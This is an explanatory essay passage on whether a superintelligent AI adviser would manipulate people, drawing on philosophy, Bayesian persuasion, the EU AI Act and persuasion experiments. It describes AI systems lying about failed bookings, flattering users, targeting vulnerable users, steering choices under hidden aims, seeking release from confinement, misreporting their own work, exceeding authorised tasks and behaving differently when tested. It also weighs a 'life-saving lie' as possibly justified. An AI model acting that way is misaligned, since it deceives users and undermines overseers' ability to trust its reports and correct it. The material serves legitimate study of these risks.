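A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase the system's reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. Suppose the council rates the adviser after every meeting and the adviser's training rewards high ratings. One path in the diagram then runs from the adviser's words to the councillors' mood and then to the reward. The adviser therefore has an incentive to influence their mood. It may still not act on that incentive, perhaps because it has had too little training to discover that flattery works.

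Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The system does not have to be conscious. By one definition they cite, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to serve its aims at least as well as any alternative. To apply that definition, researchers need to know the system's aims and its picture of the world, which they cannot easily extract from a language model.

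Covertness is how unaware people are of the ways a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people whether they are aware, but they may misunderstand how the system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues thought covertness was probably necessary for manipulation. Like Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, they classed influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and as coercion if they don't.

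Harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Under one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Researchers cannot treat every change in a person as harm, because people change anyway and many changes are good. They have to estimate how someone's views would have developed without the system, which no data records. Giving advice is difficult for the same reason. Researchers also have to decide which changes are bad, and they are unlikely to agree about changes in political opinions.

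Carroll and colleagues did not combine the criteria into a final definition, but they rejected the cautious proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation. Software that chooses maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe.

### Five test cases

Suppose the adviser has concluded that the city should relocate its low districts. It could influence the decision in any of these ways:

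- **One-sided brief.** It gives the council ten pages in which every sentence is true. It omits the strongest points in favour of the barrier and presents the pages as a balanced summary.
- **Flood of facts.** The evening before the vote, it sends 40,000 pages of accurate data. They include a study of relocation's main weakness, which it expects the councillors to miss.
- **Frightening image.** It opens its presentation with a genuine photograph of rescuers carrying a drowned child from one of the low districts.
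- **Default.** It designs a scheme that enrols every household for relocation unless the household returns a form.
- **Life-saving lie.** An hour before a storm surge, a woman refuses to leave her house. The adviser tells her that her daughter is waiting at the shelter, knowing that the daughter is abroad. She goes to the shelter and survives.

The table shows whether each case counts as manipulation under each account. The last column uses a strict definition, which Carroll and colleagues did not adopt, that requires all four criteria.

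| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Indifference | All four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided brief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it does harm |
| Flood of facts | Yes, unless the councillors see its purpose | Yes | Yes | Only if covert and harmful |
| Frightening image | No | Only if the fear is excessive | Depends on why the adviser chose it | No |
| Default | Yes, unless the form explains it | Probably not | Yes | Only if covert and harmful |
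| Life-saving lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All the accounts can condemn the one-sided brief even if everything in it is accurate. But every brief leaves something out, and even an honest ten-page summary of those 40,000 pages would omit nearly all of their content. A practical test is whether a councillor who later learned an omitted fact would have reason to change her vote. The adviser could fail this test by accident, which on Noggle's 1996 account would be a mistake rather than manipulation.

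Motive matters even more for the flood of facts. A different adviser might send the same 40,000 pages because it believes the public should see everything. On the trickery and indifference accounts, that adviser is not manipulating the councillors, although they are just as confused. If the city protected itself only by requiring full disclosure, it could not tell the two advisers apart.

The accounts disagree more sharply about the photograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. Smokers can see what the pictures are for. They would feel manipulated if they discovered that the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers. On the trickery account, whether the photograph is manipulative depends on the size of the danger. The same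 photograph may produce a sensible level of fear in a district that floods every five years and an exaggerated one in a district that floods every five hundred. On Klenk's account, it depends on whether the adviser chose the photograph to show what a flood does or because it had predicted that the photograph would win the vote.

Defaults work through inertia and the effort of changing them. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donor forms, where the default makes a large difference to how many people register. Some defenders of nudges argue that a form must have some default, so choosing one deliberately cannot be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers on a crowded subway train are bound to bump into one another, but that does not excuse Jones if he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door. A resident who never returns the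 form may hold no false belief, so the default mostly falls outside Noggle's 1996 definition. It may fit the later one, since someone who wanted to stay but never got round to saying so has made a mistake. Explaining the default on the form would mean its influence was no longer hidden, but might hardly change how many people move, because people can be slow to fill in a form even when they know what it does.

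The three philosophical accounts all class the adviser's lie to the woman in the storm as manipulation. Only a definition that requires harm does not, because the lie saved her life. Even if the lie was manipulation, it may not have been wrong, since most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On one common view, there is always a moral reason against manipulating someone, but saving a life can outweigh it. The adviser would therefore still have had a reason to try telling the woman how high the water would rise before lying to her.

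Separating the two questions this way suits a superintelligent adviser better than making harm part of the definition of manipulation. If influence counts as manipulation only when it harms someone, the adviser can deceive people whenever it correctly judges that they will benefit. Premise 1 implies that it would nearly always know better than they do, so a rule against manipulation would rarely stop it from lying.

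### The ban in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does build harm into its ban. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited companies and other organisations from selling, supplying or using certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Several conditions must all hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
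- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban therefore doesn't cover the life-saving lie, or an adviser that manipulates a whole city into a better flood plan without significantly harming anyone. It mainly protects people from being made worse off, and does much less to protect their ability to make their own decisions. It could cover the one-sided brief if the councillors chose a plan that ruined some residents, but someone would have to show that the omissions changed the vote. According to the Act's preamble, lawful and ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The Act also exempts systems that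 governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an adviser that only advised a government on whether to go to war.

The EU AI Act does not define "manipulative". When the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* to interpret the ban using incentive, intent and covertness. They considered a technique purposeful if it belongs to a systematic pattern aimed at some outcome, rather than being a chance remark. They warned that covertness usually accompanies manipulation but is sometimes a misleading sign of it.

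Intention would be hard to prove in court. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer it from the aims of the designer, the product or the user. Or they could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases. The Act's final text helps somewhat, because it covers distorting effects as well as distorting aims. But the word "purposefully" still applies to the manipulative technique, and lawyers can dispute whose purpose counts when a system discovered the technique in training. Harm may also build up slowly. The paper mentions people who lose years to mindless scrolling, though no single video does them significant harm. The Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, but they would be hard to trace to particular decisions.

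### An adviser who never lies

The one-sided brief worked because the councillors did not know what was missing. But an adviser can also steer people without lying, even when they know exactly how it reached its results. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with a model called Bayesian persuasion. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the findings honestly to a judge.

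The same numbers apply to an adviser that wants as many people as possible to move inland. Suppose a new flat would suit 30 of every 100 residents, and nobody knows which 30. Each resident will accept a flat if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of suiting them. Without advice, they all see a 30 per cent chance and refuse, which is the right decision for 70 of them.

The adviser could run a test that reveals exactly which people the flats suit. Thirty people would then accept, and all 100 would decide correctly. But the adviser wants more people to move, so it designs a weaker test, perhaps a questionnaire that detects only the most obvious reasons for staying. All 30 people the flats suit pass, and so do 30 of the other 70. Of the 60 people who pass, exactly half would be happy inland, so all 60 accept. The other 40 learn for certain that a flat would not suit them and refuse.

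| | Accept | Decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Adviser's chosen test | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Full disclosure | 30 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The adviser has persuaded 60 people to move when moving suits only 30 of them. The residents as a group are right no more often than before, because 30 people wrongly move with the test and 30 wrongly stayed without it.

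More generally, let p be the share of people whom the option suits, t the chance they require before accepting, and q the share of unsuited people who pass. For someone who passes, the chance that the option suits them is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The adviser raises q until this equals t. The share of people who accept is then p/t, here 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. No honest test can get a larger share to accept, because the flats must suit at least half of those who accept, and they suit only 30 people.

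If the flats suited 60 of every 100 residents, everyone would accept without a test. The adviser would do best by not investigating, and the other 40 would move to flats that did not suit them.

The residents do not lose on average by taking the test, which is consistent with Good's theorem about free evidence. But the adviser has designed the test so that they do not gain either, and it uses the whole benefit of the information for its own purpose.

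The accounts of manipulation also disagree about this adviser. If it announces its aim and explains the test, it hides nothing. Residents who pass the test believe, correctly, that they have an even chance of being happy inland, so the adviser has not tricked them into a false belief. But it chose this test over a better one because of how many people would move, which makes it manipulative on Klenk's account. His account seems to describe the problem best, because the adviser's reason for choosing the test is what residents can object to.

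The model rests on strong assumptions. The adviser can design any test it likes, commits to it before seeing any results, and reports every result truthfully. It knows what chance the residents require before they accept. The residents know how the test works, calculate probabilities correctly and have no other source of information. If they see exactly an even chance, they accept. The adviser and the residents start with the same beliefs.

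Economists have relaxed several of these assumptions. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the body that issues a report sometimes publishes whatever its political leader wants, and readers have to allow for that. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is the special case in which the body is fully credible. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara studied people whose initial beliefs differ from those of the person choosing the experiment. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model also requires a list of every possible state of the world. An economist who applied the model to persuasive AI in the LessWrong post *bayesian persuasion* expected that making such a list would usually be impossible in practice. The 60 per cent figure therefore doesn't predict how far an AI system could steer real people, which researchers have to measure by experiment.

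An adviser with unrestricted data access might also already know whom the flats suit, which would break the assumption that it chooses the test before it knows the answers. A sceptical resident could then reason that the adviser would have shown her any proof that a flat suited her, so its silence means the flat does not. This reasoning would protect her only if she knew how much the adviser knew. The adviser could avoid this problem by committing to the questionnaire and looking no further.

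The residents could also insist on stronger evidence. If they all refused unless the chance was at least 90 per cent, the adviser could get only about 33 of every 100 to accept, and about 97 of every 100 would decide correctly. But a resident who sees a 60 per cent chance does better by accepting, so on her own she has little reason to refuse. The council could set the standard of evidence for everyone, or choose the test itself. Requiring the adviser to tell the truth would not set a standard or take away its choice of test, so it could still steer people by deciding what they find out.

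## Why a capable adviser might manipulate

The adviser that designed the weak questionnaire aimed to get as many residents as possible to move inland. Premise 3 rules out aims of that kind, because it requires the adviser to aim only at the standard of a better decision. An adviser could end up with another aim in at least four ways. It might have goals of its own, or its training might reward it for winning approval. A reward for accurate forecasts can give it a reason to influence the events it forecasts. It may also serve whoever owns it.

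### Goals of its own

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom named the idea behind his paperclip example the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, so a system could understand exactly what people value without aiming to bring it about. The thesis is only about what is possible. Careful developers who train a system on human writing may be unlikely to give it a strange goal, but the system's intelligence would not prevent it from having one.

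Suppose the adviser's real goal is to obtain more computing power, and it can affect the world only through its answers. Honest answers would usually serve it well, since people keep consulting an adviser that is right. But occasionally it would gain more by misleading people, for example by recommending a flood barrier whose gates need a huge data centre to control them. A superintelligence would be good at spotting these occasions, so it might be honest for years and mislead people only when it had a lot to gain.

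Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, modelled manipulation as a single choice. An oracle picks one answer from a list, and at least one answer on the list would eventually lead people to release it from confinement. Release brings the highest possible reward, so any oracle that can recognise that answer will give it, whatever the question was. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst, because a design that is safe under those assumptions is also safe under milder ones. They did not estimate how likely a real system is to want release.

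The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an adviser needs goals even if it only answers questions. A superintelligence has to decide what information to gather, how to reason about it and which reply to give. Nearly all ways of doing this fail, so something must steer the system towards the few that work. Yudkowsky called that a goal, and said people overlook it because answering questions feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice that their answer depended on wanting to give one and on having bought the watch.

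Even the goal of answering questions could go wrong. Yudkowsky imagined an oracle filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. He also asked whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers the way its users do, and whether it would warn them if they were about to lose something valuable.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that the adviser must search hard for something, but not that it must search for ways to influence people. A chess program examines millions of positions without trying to unsettle its opponent, because its search covers only the board. An adviser's search is harder to limit in this way because it has to include people's reactions. To judge a relocation scheme, for example, the adviser must predict how residents will respond to what the council tells them. Yudkowsky claimed that building a safe oracle is a large and difficult alignment problem,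 not that it is impossible.

### Training on approval

An adviser that starts without a troublesome goal could still acquire one in training. Developers commonly show people pairs of a language model's replies, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score well with the second model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards whatever the raters like. If they like hearing that they are right, it can make the language model sycophantic.

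This happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. Users posted screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote, and one said on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the company explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings, such as thumbs up.

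Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training of this kind makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the method, training changes the probability of each reply like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reply's reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states something false, and before this training the model agrees in 30 per cent of its replies. If every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction, agreement rises to 54 per cent when β is 1 and to 76 per cent when β is 2. If the model had agreed in only 1 per cent of its replies, agreement would rise to just 7 per cent when β is 2, so reliable knowledge of the facts before training gives some protection.

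Training can increase sycophancy even when corrections earn more reward on average. Suppose every correction earns 1 point. Nine in ten agreeing replies earn nothing, but the most charming tenth earn 3 points, so agreement averages 0.3. Light training (β = 0.5) lowers agreement from 30 to 26 per cent, but stronger training (β = 2) raises it to 71 per cent because it strongly favours the few replies with exceptional scores. A company could therefore see sycophancy fall in a lightly trained system, then rise when it trained the same system harder on the same ratings. Shapira and colleagues also derived a change to the reward that subtracts just enough from agreement to stop training from increasing it.

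It is less clear how much people prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies, the winning reply was more agreeable than the loser in 28 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 20 per cent, and the rest were ties. Much of this preference was reasonable, since many users had said something true. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23 percentage points, but raters recruited across five countries for another collection slightly favoured disagreement. The bias therefore seems to depend on whom developers ask and how, which gives them some control over it.

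A system may also become more agreeable when it knows something about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, each written for a fictional person. Putting that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An adviser with unrestricted data access would have a far more detailed profile of everyone it spoke to, which it could use to flatter them.

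### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Sycophancy is fairly mild, but the same kind of reward can produce worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, a chatbot giving therapy-style advice learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted approval for them.

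Most people presumably would not reward a chatbot for that. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment, this time making only 2 per cent of users open to such manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity no longer showed any difference between this model and the original.

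Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When a second AI system removed the worst conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated by other language models, some in unrealistic situations. The experiments show what approval training can teach a system, but not how often this happens in commercial products. Williams and colleagues pointed to a study by Wen and colleagues that found a less extreme version of the effect with real people. In that study, training on human ratings taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. Paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect, because the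 system usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Rewarding the adviser for accuracy instead of approval would avoid these problems, but a forecast can change what it predicts. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people act on it. The usual example is a bank run. Few banks can repay all their depositors at once, so a trusted forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail.

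Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing this year if its depositors stay calm. If the adviser announces that failure is 99 per cent certain, the depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 99 per cent. Developers score the forecast by its squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, so a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Chance of failure after the announcement | Expected squared error |
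|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Either forecast would be correct once the adviser published it, but the one that ruins the bank has about a ninth of the expected error. An adviser that maximized only its score would choose that one, and in general would choose whichever forecast leads to the most predictable future.

This incentive exists only if the score depends on events that the forecast can influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse sketched a training method in which a system trained on data up to 2015 predicts 2016. This method does not create the incentive, because the system's predictions cannot change what happened in 2016. The incentive would arise if the developers continued to train the adviser by scoring its published forecasts.

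Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed what they called a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads. Usually the oracle answers, the system shuts it down with a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is:

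R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's forecast and F is what happens. S is a scoring rule that rewards an honest best estimate the most. I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it. Since the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, it has no reason to frighten depositors or persuade people to release it. It would put the bank's chance of failure at 10 per cent.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. In an experiment with fictional companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that a published forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. The oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were unpublished but remained wrong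 when they were published. An ordinary oracle could have been exactly right by forecasting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Sometimes it is useful to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A city might want to know, for example, how many people a storm would kill if nobody received a warning. But when the oracle hides its answer, the city has to go without its warning. The city can't get around this by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

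The oracle also learns only from the hidden answers, and only about things an automatic system can check. It can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors try the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. For it to learn about the choice between the barrier and relocation, the city would have to carry out one plan without reading the advice, then wait decades for the result. The design therefore suits short-term forecasts much better than the long-term choices supporters most want advice on.

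### The owner's interests

An adviser can be perfectly aligned with the company that runs it and still manipulate its users. The company might earn a commission on some insurance plans. If the adviser favoured those plans only when they were almost as good as the best alternative, each customer would lose a little and would find it hard to prove. A government that owned an adviser might want citizens to hear mainly the facts that support its policies.

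An adviser could learn to manipulate users without its owner intending it. Williams and colleagues noted that training on user satisfaction makes commercial sense for companies, because the ratings are free and satisfied people use a product more. If influencing users raises whatever the company measures, training can reinforce that influence.

For example, suppose an adviser recommends ten films and earns a point for each one the user enjoys. She has broad, unusual tastes, so it can please her only 60 per cent of the time. It could instead start with two formulaic thrillers, each with a 30 per cent chance of pleasing her, to give her a taste for more. After that, it could please her 90 per cent of the time.

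| | First two films | Last eight films | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present taste | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Change her taste | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 7.8 |

Changing her taste scores 1.8 points higher, although she enjoys the first two films less. People may disagree about whether her later enjoyment should count in full, but the score includes all of it. The two strategies tie at four films, so changing her taste scores higher only if the adviser plans over more than four. An adviser that optimized each recommendation separately would have no reason to change her taste, but it would also ignore a recommendation's good long-term effects, such as teaching her to enjoy something difficult.

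Williams and colleagues cited simulations in which recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on video and shopping sites, developed this kind of incentive. When they trained language models over as many as ten steps, the training was unstable and did not make the models noticeably more harmful than shorter training did. They expected better training methods to make any such manipulation more effective.

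MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped that users would abandon dishonest advisers for honest ones. Users would have to notice the difference first, but participants in Anthropic's *Project Deal* rated the deals made by weaker agents just as fair as those made by stronger ones. The film-lover would be even less likely to leave, because she ends up happier with the service than she was at the start.

### A system that only explains and predicts

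*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to avoid most of these incentives. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to understand the world, not to please people or get things done. It would treat human statements as evidence to explain, so it might learn why people say that a bank is safe without repeating the claim.

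Such a system would have no incentive to seek a rating, a commission or its own release. If developers scored it only on events that its answers could not affect, it would also have no incentive to start a bank run by predicting one. This seems a serious reply to Yudkowsky, because the system could search very hard for good explanations without searching for ways to change its listeners.

However, people want recommendations from an adviser, so someone has to turn the predictions into recommendations. An official could ask the Scientist AI which speech would make most residents accept relocation, and an accurate answer might be a manipulative speech. A company could connect it to a program that queries it for the action that would best serve some goal and then takes that action, which would make the combined system an agent. The 2025 paper was a research proposal, so it did not show that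 a superintelligent predictor would stay free of goals. If the approach works, it would remove the machine's own reasons to manipulate people but not those of its owner and users.

### What developers reported in 2026

Supporters can also point out that developers already train their systems not to behave in these ways, with some success. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, reports that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. But Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes its behaviour harder to monitor.

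Two weeks later, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

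Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, find out what had gone wrong and reward the correct behaviour in further training.

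OpenAI published the system card, or safety report, for the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The larger one also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

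A system that recognises a test might behave well only during tests. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are still informative. Even so, the company's audits found models that invented replacement records without telling the user.

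Most of these reports are about systems that misdescribe their own work, which is different from trying to steer a person's decision. But Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot also misdescribed its work because users rewarded apparent success. The 2026 results show that training can reduce deception, but also that deception can return in the next version of the same product. An adviser that helps decide whether a country goes to war would need a much more consistent record of honesty.

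Reducing flattery does not guarantee better advice either. Infobae reported that OpenAI updated the free version of ChatGPT on 29 October to make it briefer and less flattering. The updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its replies also became 12 per cent shorter, so the change in tone may not have caused the additional errors.

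### Whether intelligence brings better values

Some people expect a superintelligence to have good values because it is intelligent. Many cruel beliefs rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which a better thinker would correct. If moral truths exist, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, a superintelligence might become more ethical than any human.

An adviser could understand people well without caring about them. A skilled fraudster may understand a victim's distress very well and use that understanding to choose his words. Shapira and colleagues cited several studies in which larger language models were more sycophantic than smaller ones. Later, more capable models have improved on some measures, but their developers were training them against sycophancy, so the improvement is weak evidence that intelligence alone brings better values.

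Better reasoning can also make a model better at justifying harmful advice. When Williams and colleagues let their models write private notes before replying, the models nearly always justified such advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading the facts they had been given. These were small models, and their notes may not reflect what actually produced the replies. A superintelligence might reason its way to better values, but its intelligence alone is not enough reason to count on that.

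### Whether good advice needs manipulation

The last defence is that manipulation is mainly useful to people who give bad advice. A doctor with the right treatment can show the patient the test results and invite a second opinion, whereas a quack has to discourage questions. An adviser that expects to be consulted for years could also lose people's trust if they caught it in a single lie.

This is a good argument when people can recognise good advice, but they often can't. In the earlier calculation, people rejected about 600 good corrections in 10,000 decisions, although the adviser was almost always right. An adviser could improve people's decisions by manipulating them into accepting such corrections, and it would have a reason to do so whether it was rewarded for good outcomes or cared about the people themselves. Clearer explanations would persuade some of these people, but the adviser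 would still have a reason to manipulate the rest.

So premise 3 does not rule out manipulation even if it is true. If decisions are judged only by their results, an adviser that aims only at better decisions should tell the woman in the storm that her daughter is at the shelter. To leave people free to refuse good advice, the adviser would also have to judge decisions by how people reach them.

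## How far AI can steer people's decisions

Even an adviser with a reason to manipulate people might not be good at it. In 2026 researchers published three experiments that measured how much current AI systems can influence people. In one, the systems argued for political positions and competed with some of the world's best debaters. In another, they gave shopping and personal advice while secretly steering people towards a bad choice. In the third, professional analysts used an AI assistant with an undisclosed preference between two reasonable methods.

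### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, a participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for around 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

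The AI systems came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They raised agreement by about 12.9 points more than the control conversations did, which was well ahead of every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

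The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was, and none of the 275 they assessed from the first two studies beat the AI average.

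Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people. Suppose 60 of every 100 residents in the coastal city oppose relocation, and each has one such conversation. If no supporters change their minds, support would rise from 40 to 69 per cent after conversations with AI, and to between 54 and 60 per cent after conversations with people.

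People do not always act on a changed opinion, so another of the experiments used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to advice about selling a house.

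### The number of claims

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each one. The AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

To try to close this gap, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, during which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it, when each group was compared only with the AI systems in the same study. The figure of 4.6 comes from an analysis that pooled three studies. The researchers also limited a version of the AI to roughly human speed and message length. Its lead over the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

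The restrictions cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how much they changed people's opinions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. There were only 13 groups, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways, so these figures don't prove that the claims changed people's opinions. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion.

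Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The truth gave these persuaders little advantage, which weakens the argument that an adviser with good advice has no need to manipulate. But an honest adviser would lose little by keeping to accurate claims, if it could find enough of them.

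### Advisers with a hidden aim

People in those conversations could at least see which side their partner was on. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers whose aims were hidden from users. *PNAS* published the final version in September 2026.

The 233 participants each considered three imaginary decisions. Some chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others chose how to handle a personal problem, such as a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be worse. The bad purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and then rated them again.

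One group had a neutral adviser, and a second had an adviser with a hidden aim. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the published version, secret instructions awarded the second adviser 100 points if the user ended up preferring one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and nothing for the best. A third group's adviser had the same kind of hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics, such as creating guilt or false urgency.

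In the personal decisions, people switched to a worse option in about 42 per cent of cases with either of the secretly instructed advisers, compared with 13 per cent with the neutral one. In the purchases, they switched in about 60 per cent of cases with the instructed advisers. The preprint gives two figures for purchases with the neutral adviser, 28 per cent in its results and 36 per cent in its abstract. The published version puts the increase at up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal decisions. People may have resisted more in personal matters because they relied more on their own intuition.

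Most users noticed nothing wrong. In the purchasing decisions, 87 per cent of those whose adviser had a hidden aim but no special tactics called it helpful, as did 79 per cent of those whose adviser had both, compared with 97.5 per cent of those with a neutral adviser.

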